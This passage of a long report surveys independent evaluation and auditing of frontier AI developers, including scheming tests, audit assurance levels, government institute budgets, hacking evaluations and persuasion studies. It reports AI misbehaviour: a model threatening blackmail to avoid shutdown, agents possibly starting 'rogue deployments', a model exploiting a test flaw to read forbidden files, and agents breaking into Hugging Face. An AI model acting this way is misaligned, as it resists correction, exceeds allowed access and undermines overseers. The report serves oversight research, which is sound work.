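For the second claim, the testers need to draw out the worst a model would do, which evaluators call elicitation. To measure an ability, they give the model good tools and repeated attempts, and sometimes use a version without refusals, as SecureBio did for part of its work on Astra. To study behaviour, they change the situation. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic researchers gave models a fictional user's emails, which revealed that the user planned to shut the model down and was having an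 affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair. Aengus Lynch, the study's lead author, said the researchers closed off the model's other options one at a time, for instance by adding that the chief executive was unreachable on a plane.

An experiment like this can show that a model is capable of blackmail, but not how often it would happen in ordinary use. In July 2025 UK AISI criticised many scheming tests for relying on anecdotes, lacking hypotheses and control conditions, and drawing exaggerated conclusions. A control for the blackmail scenario could use the same emails without the planned shutdown, to test whether the threat of shutdown made a difference. Apollo's four claims address part of the criticism because they give evaluators a hypothesis before testing begins.

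As the last step, Apollo plans to write two reports on its methods, conclusions and limitations, including any questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, even evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may then explain how the removals affect its conclusions. A stricter rule applies to conversations with employees. Apollo can publish information from them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer said that managers had rushed a safety check, readers might learn only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

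METR's published reviews are examples of such a judgement. For its review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2025) used internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees, and it tried to mark the conclusions that depended on this private evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) assesses Anthropic's main claims on three dimensions, including whether the company provided adequate information. The result is usually a reasoned opinion rather than a pass or fail. For example, METR judged in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that AI agents inside the four companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments" (unauthorised operations of their own) but could not have made them very hard to stop.

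### Auditing the company as well as the model

Apollo's assessment mostly covers models and the controls around them. In a January 2026 paper, Miles Brundage and colleagues call for auditors to go further and examine the whole company. These audits would depend on "deep, secure access to non-public information". Brundage, who formerly led policy research at OpenAI, heads the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which launched the same month.

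An auditor would interview staff and see the inner workings of models, the training process, records of how the company divides its computing power, and documents about how it makes decisions. Access would depend on the scope of the audit and the level of confidence required. Particularly sensitive material might go only to a few members of the team, who would read it on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. In some cases, an AI system could summarise information that the company would not show to outsiders.

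Evaluators would audit companies because testing a model in isolation can lead to the wrong conclusion about the overall risk. A model may refuse dangerous requests in every test, but thieves could still copy it from a poorly protected server and remove the refusals. Models that a company never releases can also cause harm. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to consider software, computing hardware and management together. They found that outside assessments at the end of 2025 mainly covered models' abilities and behaviour, and gave much less coverage to safety culture or how companies manage risk. Most evaluators had only the same access as an ordinary customer.

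Audits can differ greatly in depth, so the paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell readers how much confidence an audit justifies:

- AAL-1 matches the best current practice. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can speak mainly about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as the starting point for all frontier AI, and count METR's review of Anthropic's 2025 report on sabotage risk among the first examples.
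- AAL-2 adds more private information, less reliance on the company's word and a fuller assessment of risk across the company. The paper sets this as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
- AAL-3 continues in the same direction. The auditor takes fewer assumptions for granted and verifies more claims directly, across the company's systems and processes. This isn't yet feasible, technically or organisationally.
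- AAL-4 adds enough confidence to rule out significant deception by the company. It isn't yet feasible either, and the paper calls for research and pilot audits to develop the methods for both upper levels.

An AAL-1 auditor can notice an error, such as a company's argument not following from its evidence, but would have trouble detecting deception, such as someone leaving out the worst test results. No audit available in 2026 can rule out such deception, though people who hear "independently audited" may assume that it does. Brundage and colleagues point to the same misunderstanding in financial auditing, where people often believe a clean audit guarantees that there was no fraud.

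They also want each audit finding to state the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse when those conditions change. Periodic checks would cover things that change slowly, such as management, and automatic monitoring would cover things that change from day to day. A new release or a serious incident would trigger a further review.

Some of this is becoming law in Illinois. *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), by MINT, a research group on AI ethics and governance, reports that on July 6, 2026, Governor JB Pritzker signed a bill that AVERI supported. Starting January 1, 2028, the bill requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries of them.

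### The embedding pledges and what followed

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators access like that of an employee, much more than most had received before. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development of advanced models, with "embedded" evaluators working inside the companies as a first step. OpenAI's Sam Altman made the same commitment on September 12. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI spoke of "editorial independence".

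Two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that as late as October 5, Anthropic and OpenAI still wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish because they feared losing trade secrets. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it wanted only to have confidential information removed, not to approve the full text of reports.

Anthropic's agreement with METR followed on October 15. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal tools broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's risk assessors. The six can publish assessments of risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval. Anthropic can request only limited redactions, such as of customer data, legally privileged information and some details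 of model design.

METR's terms are exceptional even at Anthropic. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, summarising a TechCrunch report, describes three tiers of outside evaluator, and METR is the only one in the top tier. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less information but can publish without permission. Those in the bottom tier, including SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's consent to publish.

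OpenAI's four agreements of November 16 are more limited. Apollo's project lasts four months. Transluce has six weeks, with a longer assessment intended for early 2027. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledges that the scope is narrower than METR had proposed. Goodfire, which studies how models work internally, will help OpenAI monitor and debug its training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Zvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

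OpenAI says the agreements fulfil its commitments under the White House accord. Zvi finds that plausible but thinks the agreements fall well short of Altman's pledge. The projects are short, the evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and none of the four assessments checks whether the company follows its own safety rules. In the terms of *Frontier AI Auditing*, OpenAI has commissioned evaluations of its models and safeguards, but not yet an audit of the company. METR's role at Anthropic is closer to an audit because METR can examine the company's practices as well as its models.

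### The evaluators' conditions

The evaluators had tried to settle such terms in advance. On September 18, six days after Altman's pledge, the AI Evaluator Forum published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatures. It later passed 200, including that of Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI. The letter's demands apply to all frontier companies, though The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) presented it as a reply to the two chief executives' offers.

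The letter's signatories want evaluators to keep full editorial control over their findings, disclose conflicts of interest and take steps to reduce them. A frontier company that embeds an evaluation organisation should not own or govern it, have other significant business with it, or make payment depend on its findings. Evaluators should be open about their methods, results and terms of access. The signatories want that access to cover serious incidents and how companies train, deploy and oversee their systems, as well as the models themselves. They also want evaluators to be protected from retaliation.

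The first contracts meet these conditions unevenly. METR's agreement with Anthropic comes close to meeting the condition on editorial control, but SecureBio's does not, because Anthropic can refuse permission to publish. The first evaluator Anthropic named was Faculty, Accenture's AI business. Accenture and Anthropic have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, according to the Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, which is hard to reconcile with the condition on other business. Anthropic also pays for Accenture's work, though it says the money should come from pooled or government sources in the long term.

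The letter has no legal force, so a company can accept some of its conditions and ignore others. Outsiders can still compare each new contract with those conditions if the company publishes the terms.

### Do the specialists share one set of worries?

The main objection to specialist review is that the best-known groups choose their questions from a single tradition of concern about AI. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, an essay by a critic in the "AI safety" community, describes evaluations as that community's flagship project. It names Apollo, METR and UK AISI as the leading examples, and says such work has become the usual choice for people who want to prevent human extinction. METR's account of its mission fits this description, since it emphasizes the danger that humanity could lose control of AI systems more capable than people.

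That outlook affects what gets tested. OpenAI's four assessments cover alignment, monitoring and the internal workings of models. None covers discrimination, privacy or distressed users, the harms that the Center for Democracy & Technology fears a narrow system would miss. The groups are also close to one another. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that members of the AI Evaluator Forum have substantial ties to AI companies through their donors and through staff who move between the members and the companies.

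The evaluators' answer is partly in the letter, which asks companies to embed several organisations with different viewpoints and expertise, and to let them explain where they disagree. *Frontier AI Auditing* also takes a wider view of risk than the objection suggests. Its audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and "emergent social phenomena", such as emotional dependence on chatbots and AI-induced psychosis. Brundage and colleagues found that California's and New York's frontier AI laws leave out this last category. Brundage's co-authors include people from METR, Apollo and Transluce, but also law professors, an insurance specialist and an employee of the product-testing firm UL Solutions.

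These answers only partly meet the objection. The letter calls for coverage of "priority risk areas" without saying who sets the priorities, so a company could comply by inviting five groups that all study loss of control. The auditing paper deliberately excludes economic disruption from its framework, without objecting to others auditing for it.

The specialists criticise one another despite their shared concern. UK AISI, which the essay places in the same movement as Apollo and METR, published the sharp critique of scheming tests in 2025. But that dispute was about how to test for scheming, and it did not add discrimination or privacy to what these groups test.

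## What expertise does each part of a review need?

A decision to release a frontier model depends on at least eight questions. A testing laboratory has the methods to answer three of them: what the model can do, how it behaves, and whether its safeguards hold. The other five concern attackers, victims, users, the law, and how much risk people will accept. The table lists the field best equipped to answer each question, with an example of what reviewers without that training could miss.

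| Question | Field that supplies the answer | What a reviewer without it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| What can the model do? | Machine learning, with experts in the subject of the test | A low score may reflect refusals or poor tools, with the ability still there |
| How does it behave? | Alignment research and experimental design | The model may behave well only because it has recognised the test |
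| Do the safeguards hold? | Computer security | An attacker can split a forbidden task into harmless-looking requests |
| Who would misuse it? | Intelligence analysis, criminology, terrorism studies | Most people who could carry out an attack have no wish to |
| How much harm would follow? | Public health, engineering and economics, depending on the threat | Hospitals may take months to install a fix that exists within days |
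| What benefits does a delay cost? | Economics, with knowledge of how people use the model | An older model may already provide most of the benefit |
| What does the law require? | Law | Some duties apply even when the expected benefits exceed the harm |
| How much risk is acceptable? | Ethics, economics and law can set out the options, but none can make the choice | A pass mark also decides who bears the remaining risk |

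In practice the questions overlap. A model's biology score matters only compared with what the user could have done without the model, so someone has to test people as well as the model. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found such "human uplift" testing in only two official documents, the EU's code of practice and a 2024 account of UK AISI's approach to evaluations.

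Different organisations are also suited to different questions. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023) gives developers the main responsibility for evaluating the system itself, but says governments, civic groups and other outsiders are often better placed to study its effects on society, partly because regulators may have access to public data.

### How a mistake about attackers can reverse a verdict

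A simple calculation illustrates why the non-technical questions matter. All the numbers in it are invented.

Suppose that 200 groups attempt a certain kind of attack each year, each with a 0.05% chance of success, so that one attack succeeds every ten years on average. A new model would double each group's chance, adding an average of 0.1 successful attacks a year. At $20 billion per successful attack, the added loss would average $2 billion a year. The developer's safeguards stop 90% of the added risk, which leaves $0.2 billion. Holding the model back for a year would cost the public $1 billion in lost benefits, so releasing it is the better choice.

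| | Groups | Added loss before safeguards | Share stopped | Added loss remaining | Cost of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | 200 | $2 billion | 90% | $0.2 billion | $1 billion | Release |
| Weaker safeguards | 200 | $2 billion | 40% | $1.2 billion | $1 billion | Wait |
| More attackers | 1,200 | $12 billion | 90% | $1.2 billion | $1 billion | Wait |

If the safeguards stop only 40% of the added risk, the remaining loss is $1.2 billion and waiting is better. Overestimating the safeguards is a technical error, and a security team with more time to attack them might have found it.

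The verdict also flips if 1,200 groups attempt the attack, even if the safeguards work exactly as the testers said. More testing of the model would not reveal the mistake in the assumed number of groups, because that number is a fact about the outside world. An intelligence analyst or a criminologist would have a better chance of noticing it.

A review could help its readers by stating how wrong each estimate would have to be to change the result. With 200 groups, release is better as long as the safeguards stop more than half of the added risk. If the safeguards stop 90%, release is better as long as there are fewer than 1,000 groups. Changing only the economist's estimate could also reverse the result, since waiting would be better if a year's delay cost only $0.15 billion.

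The calculation also includes a value judgement. It treats an extra one-in-ten chance of losing $20 billion as equal to a certain loss of $2 billion, although many people would pay more than that to avoid a disaster. It leaves out whether the victims would share in the model's benefits, and it assumes that a year's delay avoids a year's harm, when the same risk may arrive later. Experts can point out these assumptions, but who has the authority to accept them is a separate question. The law may also forbid a release that the calculation favours.

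### From a biology test to an estimate of deaths

Researchers have made real calculations of this kind. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimated the risk that one person or a very small group would engineer a virus and start an epidemic. The estimate combines six quantities:

- the number of people with various levels of scientific training
- the share of them who could make a virus in a laboratory
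- the share whom the authorities would still catch or stop
- the share who would try in a given year
- the chance that an attack would grow into an epidemic
- the number of deaths if it did

Righetti then considered a future AI system that enabled another 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped people produce satisfactory attack plans. Without further precautions, the yearly chance of an epidemic from such an attack would rise from 0.15% to about 1%. That would mean roughly 12,000 additional expected deaths a year, or about $100 billion in damage, a level that counts as severe harm under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

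A laboratory trial can measure how many people could make the virus with a model's help, but not how many would want to or how far the disease would spread. Estimating those requires people who study terrorism and epidemics, and the estimates are very uncertain. Righetti's 90% range for the yearly chance of an epidemic with AI help runs from 0.15% to about 13%. Six subject experts and five superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, reviewed the work. Their medians were similar, and their uncertainty was also high.

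*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reached a comparable result by asking a larger panel for forecasts directly. The 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI models reached several levels of ability, including matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

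The same difficulty arises outside biology. METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025) reports significant disagreement over what tests of AI research ability imply. Some people expect automated research to transform the economy, while others doubt the effect would be so large. Better measurement alone would not settle this, because they disagree about what happens after a model passes the tests.

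### Who should build each test

Technical questions don't all belong with the same institution either. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) considers who should develop a test, a step that comes before running it and interpreting the result. A public body can build the test itself or work with experts it has hired. An AI company can build it in-house. Either can also pay an independent group to build it.

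Their criteria cover both the risk and the method. On the risk, they ask:

- how rare the necessary subject knowledge is
- whether the work requires classified information
- how urgently reviewers need the test
- whether the developer of the test has good incentives to prevent the harm

On the method, they ask:

- how much access to the AI model the work requires
- how much the work costs
- what technical skills it takes, such as drawing out hidden abilities
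- how easily a public body could verify that the finished test works

Policymakers choosing a reviewer first rule out anyone who lacks the skills, clearance, access or money. Among the rest, they look for speed and independence. If the best candidate has a conflict of interest, they ask whether and how quickly a public body would notice a faulty test.

Under these criteria, the subject of a test is a poor guide to who should build it. A test of whether a model can give detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons may need classified data and deep access to the model, so Thurnherr and colleagues assign it to government institutes. A study of whether a model helps people use unclassified biological knowledge mainly needs expertise in biology, so they recommend public funding for several independent groups, and possibly a requirement that AI companies develop their own tests that others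 can verify. They recommend the same for tests of hacking misuse that need only ordinary access to a model.

Employees of SecureBio and Apollo Research, which might receive such funding, co-wrote the memo, although it warns that evaluators who depend on AI companies for work may produce favourable results. A more basic limit is that the criteria apply once someone has chosen a risk to test for, so they offer little help in finding harms that nobody has listed. The memo acknowledges that many of the answers will change over time and depend on poorly studied questions, including how large particular AI risks are.

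### What other high-risk industries do

The memo adapts a framework from *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024), which compares who develops the audit, who collects the evidence and who judges it in nine auditing systems. Eight are American and cover aircraft, medical software, radio devices, company accounts, securities ratings, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and defence contractors. The ninth is the EU's system for large online platforms.

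From these cases they derived three steps for deciding who should audit:

1. Assess how critical the audit is. It is more critical if the possible harm to outsiders is severe or uncertain, the information is sensitive, or the company's claims are expensive to verify. A critical audit needs a public body or an auditor that a public body appoints.
2. Assess who can do the work efficiently. This depends on existing staff, skills and access, and on the number of audits. A large volume of routine work favours private firms.
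3. Choose the auditors whose independence and resources fit the first two answers.

Public bodies are heavily involved in every stage of aircraft audits. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the government checks the auditors, because there are far too many kinds of device for officials to examine each one and the potential harm is relatively low.

By this reasoning, public bodies should take part directly in AI tests that concern critical risks, require access to a model's inner workings and involve sensitive information. Private auditors under public supervision could examine company governance and security, and run simpler tests. Stein and colleagues also say that governance audits need compliance specialists and security audits need security professionals. Attempts to draw out dangerous behaviour need both subject experts and machine-learning experts,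 while studies of a model's effects on society need social scientists.

Stein and colleagues estimate that a jurisdiction such as the US or the EU would need hundreds of staff. They took the number of auditing staff at existing regulators and scaled it to the size of the American generative AI industry, then $25 billion a year. The medical-device regulator's ratio gives 100 to 200 people, the aviation regulator's gives 600 to 900, and the ratio for nuclear cybersecurity gives 1,250 to 2,000. The estimate is only a rough guide because it varies so much with the choice of comparison. The industry has also grown since 2024, and Stein and colleagues acknowledge that demand for audits may not track the industry's size.

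They also estimated the work task by task, for a future in which the risks prove highly critical. For each model, expert attempts to draw out dangerous abilities could occupy 10 to 100 people for a month. Studies of how people interact with the model and studies of its effects on society could each need the same number. An automated benchmark might take one to three people for a week. On these figures, an office that took social effects seriously would need about as many people to study them as to search for dangerous abilities, so adding one economist to a technical team would not be enough.

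Existing offices are small by comparison. UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff and an annual budget of £66 million, according to Brundage and colleagues, while the EU's model-evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began. The industry cases suggest that most new staff would be technical. At the US Food and Drug Administration, which assesses medical devices directly, specialists make up more than 70% of auditing teams. Regulators that mainly supervise private auditors can employ more generalists.

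These comparisons describe how industries divide the work but don't measure whether the division prevents accidents. Stein and colleagues assume that an audit works better when the auditor's strengths match the type of risk. That is plausible, but nine cases cannot prove it, and political history shaped many of the arrangements.

### Do specialists judge risk better than generalists?

Someone still has to estimate things that no test can measure, such as the number of future attackers. The largest comparison of specialists and generalists on such questions is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Some of the 169 participants were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and biological threats, and the rest were superforecasters.

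*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), an economic report that uses the tournament's biological forecasts, describes how the tournament worked. Participants first made forecasts alone, then debated in online groups made up of either experts or superforecasters. The organisers later merged the groups, and everyone debated again before submitting new forecasts. Since many outcomes lie decades away, the organisers offered bonuses for writing persuasive explanations and for correctly predicting other participants' forecasts.

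The experts and superforecasters ended far apart. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the median expert's chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 as 20%, and the median superforecaster's as 9%. For human extinction, the figures were 6% and 1%. The gap was widest on AI and nearly disappeared for catastrophes caused by natural diseases. For these, Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* gives forecasts of 0.85% for biological-risk experts and 1% for superforecasters. The two groups were probably closer on this risk because both could work from the same record of past epidemics.

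Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion did not materially move either side. They suggest that people looked for evidence to confirm their views once they were unlikely to face an embarrassing correction. In comments on the institute's announcement, some participants blamed the format, describing long written threads among mostly anonymous users and replies that took more than a week. A review panel could avoid those problems, but it would also lack early feedback about rare disasters.

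By 2025 the organisers could check 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate overall. On AI, both groups expected too little progress, and the superforecasters did worse. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by then, and the experts 8.6%. Accuracy on the short-term questions had no clear relationship with people's views about long-term risk, so we can't use it to decide whose estimate for 2100 to trust.

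In a later study of biology, the specialists did worse. Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI's biological abilities, gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some could use only the internet, and others could also use AI models from mid-2025. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict how many novices would complete all three core tasks.

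| | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Median virologist's prediction | 30% | 40% |
| Median superforecaster's prediction | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew the tasks best, but their predictions were furthest from the result. Perhaps people who do this work every day forget how hard it is for a beginner. But the groups were small, and the differences between their predictions were not statistically significant. The trial also used models that are now well over a year old, so it is better evidence about the forecasters than about what a novice could do with a current model.

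Specialists also differ widely. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that roughly half of the variation in AI experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. A review that consulted only one or two specialists could therefore get a very different answer by choosing different people.

### What forecasting studies cannot show about reviewing a model

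No one in these studies reviewed a frontier model before release. The forecasters did not inspect a company's monitoring, question its staff or attack its safeguards, and those tasks require technical skill regardless of the forecasting results. The studies also did not compare an evaluation group such as METR with a mixed body such as the EU's scientific panel. Superforecasters are generalists with an unusual talent for prediction, which an economist or lawyer on a review panel may not share.

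Part of the gap between the medians in the 2022 tournament may also come from who joined and stayed, rather than from what they knew. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which concern about human extinction is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

Estimates of very small risks also depend on the wording of the question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) cites a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed almost a millionfold depending on how the researchers asked. Experts may be less easily swayed, but a review that reports a single probability should publish the exact question that produced it.

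In the tournament, the median of all the participants' forecasts was substantially more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. At little expense, a review body could collect its members' estimates separately before any discussion, then publish the median and the spread. A later project by the Forecasting Research Institute suggests how to handle the disagreements that remain. It brought together 22 people, some of whom put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and others at 0.12%. They looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds. Reviewers could similarly write down, before testing starts, which results would make them oppose a release.

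## What have government institutes and specialist evaluators found so far?

Reviewers' actual reviews are better evidence about them than forecasting tournaments, which are only indirect evidence. In 2025 and 2026, UK AISI, CAISSI, METR, Apollo Research and a few others tested frontier models and, more recently, investigated incidents. UK AISI publishes much of its work, but CAISSI has stopped publishing its assessments, and many private evaluators' findings are public only as a few paragraphs in a company's system card.

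### Budgets and staff of the two government institutes

Reports seem to disagree about how far UK AISI outspends its American counterpart, CAISI. In July 2026, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put CAISI's budget for the year at about $15 million and UK AISI's at almost six times as much. In November, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, put CAISI's budget at $10 million and UK AISI's at about eight times that.

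The two budget figures for CAISSI differ mostly because of a loan. Congress appropriated $10 million, which matches the AP's figure. CAISSI also has a $10 million loan from the federal Technology Modernization Fund, spread over two years, and Transformer added half of it to this year's money to get $15 million. UK AISI's annual budget of £66 million is worth about $88 million at $1.33 to the pound, which is 5.9 times $15 million and 8.8 times $10 million. The $15 million figure is the better guide to what CAISSI can spend this year, while $10 million is the better guide to what it can count on later.

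Some British figures are much higher. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* mentions £360 million of government backing, and Mint's *AI oversight* mentions £240 million received in 2025. Both sums appear to cover several years, so comparing them with one year of American spending would be misleading. The gap is still likely to widen. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the British government announced another £120 million for the institute on October 24. The House bill that Transformer considered most likely to help CAISI soon would raise its funding to only $20 million.

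UK AISI has more than three times as many staff as CAISI, according to Transformer. Its website lists over 100 technical staff, along with policy and strategy teams whose members have worked in national security and the prime minister's office. CAISI is small, but Transformer described its technical talent as among the strongest in Washington. In July its head of AI safety was Paul Christiano, who previously led model alignment work at OpenAI.

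Expertise has not guaranteed either institute influence over decisions or access to models. The American office seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the government shut the model down in June, but Transformer found little sign that the results affected the decision. UK AISI was the only government body outside the US to test Claude Mythos Preview in April, and it published its findings within six days of the model's announcement. Five months later, Anthropic declined to let UK AISI test Mythos 5.1 before release. Ticong reports that this caused concern inside the British government.

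### Three reviews of GPT-5.5

OpenAI's April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 allows a closer comparison of testing quality than budgets do, because CAISI, UK AISI and the security company Irregular all tested the model's hacking ability. OpenAI gave both government institutes a version representative of the planned release and another that refused fewer requests.

| Reviewer | What it tested | What the card reports |
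|---|---|---|
| CAISSI (then CAISI) | Hacking puzzles, a search for software flaws, and questioning by experts | Better than earlier GPT models on the first two; a marginal gain over GPT-5.3-Codex in the experts' questioning |
| UK AISI | Separate hacking tasks and simulated attacks on whole networks | Solved 90.5% of expert-level tasks within five attempts, against 71.4% for GPT-5.4; completed a 32-step attack in one of ten attempts |
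| Irregular | Single hacking skills and longer scenarios | Solved 7 of 11 scenarios, against 5 for GPT-5.4; average success rose from 9% to 26% |

All three found an improvement, but only two gave numbers. Without scores from CAISSI, outsiders can't tell how large a "marginal" gain was or compare it with the next model's. CAISSI may have given OpenAI and other agencies much more detail than the card contains, so the short entry doesn't prove that the testing was weak.

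In its entry, UK AISI also explains how far to trust its scores. The margin of error on the expert-level tasks was about 13 percentage points either way. The simulated network had no active defenders, which made the attack easier than a real one would be. But the model's results were still improving at the testers' limit on how much text it could process per attempt, so an attacker with more money might do better. The model failed a second simulation, of an industrial control system.

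Irregular also found that the average cost of each success in its longer scenarios was 2.7 times lower than with GPT-5.4. How much that matters depends on how many more people would attempt an attack at the lower price.

In a broader comparison in July, Transformer reported that the system cards for GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities that UK AISI had found, and none from CAISSI. The table of contents in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) is consistent with this. It lists three sections on UK AISI's work, covering alignment, monitoring and safeguards, and one on Apollo Research's, but no heading mentions CAISSI. Transformer's report is the only source here for the claim about Anthropic's card.

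Even if Transformer is right about both companies, the comparison covers only a few months. CAISSI's results appeared in the GPT-5.5 card in April, and in June the Trump administration stopped the office from publishing its own assessments. The cards are therefore better evidence of what CAISSI has been able to show the public than of what it has found.

### What companies did with the findings

Most of the documented effects of these evaluations are fixes to problems the testers found. The New York Times reported in May that UK AISI had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested. AISI's testers had recently needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot. The testers share such results with the companies, which try to fix the problems and report back. According to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 system card, company staff reproduce each reported way around the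 safeguards, add a protection and test again.

It is hard to find a clear public case in which an outside evaluator's finding led a company to delay or cancel a release. The most drastic intervention of 2026, the suspension of Claude Fable 5, began with a warning from another company and ended in a government order. Companies may quietly change their plans before an announcement, so that the public sees only the final decision. Sometimes an evaluation also gives a company no reason to change its plans, as when METR's tests of Mythos 5's ability to do AI research agreed with Anthropic's own conclusion.

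When an outsider finds something, the company usually decides how much it matters. An external testing partner saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files it should not have been able to reach. Anthropic disclosed the episode and rated it "low severity". The rating may be right, but it came from the company that wanted to release the model.

### What social science added at UK AISI

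UK AISI's research on persuasion is the clearest example so far of social scientists contributing to a technical institute. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares AI models with human persuaders in four experiments. The study, first released in June, includes 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The researchers came from UK AISI, Oxford, Stanford and the London School of Economics.

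In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation. The researchers randomly assigned them to an AI persuader, a human persuader, or a control chat about a non-political subject. In the first experiment, the median persuasive conversation lasted 14 minutes.

The researchers gave the human side several advantages. The best persuaders could win up to £1,000. The 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, chose the policy topics and had about eight paid hours to research them. Most of the debaters later returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place.

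| Human persuaders | Change in opinion compared with the control (percentage points) | AI's lead (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary participants | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

To find the cause of the AI's lead over the coached debaters, the researchers restricted it to messages of human length, sent at human speed, and the lead disappeared. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted one about 12. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted the change in opinion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also poor at noticing when a persuader's claims were false.

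A fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI model or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control, the AI increased the average donation by about 21 pence, and the canvassers increased it by about 7 pence.

In September the researchers contacted the participants again. Among those who replied, the AI's effect on political opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give about four and a half months later.

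These results would be difficult to get by testing a model alone. A technical team could show that a model writes convincing arguments, but not that its advantage depends on volume or that most of the effect fades. The role of volume suggests a possible safeguard, since limits on message length and speed removed the AI's lead in this setting. The fading implies that the danger depends partly on how often people talk to the model. The experiments also had the hypotheses and control groups that UK AISI had found missing from many tests for scheming.

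The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, so the effect may differ among people who never chose to have such a conversation. This kind of research is also slow. The September follow-up reached people whose conversations dated back as far as the previous autumn, and some of the models, such as GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, were already old by then. Such research can inform policy on persuasive AI in general, but no company would finish a comparable study in the days it usually allows for testing before a launch.

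### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident

The most detailed specialist work of 2026 was an investigation of an incident after it had happened. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their findings and the terms on which they worked.

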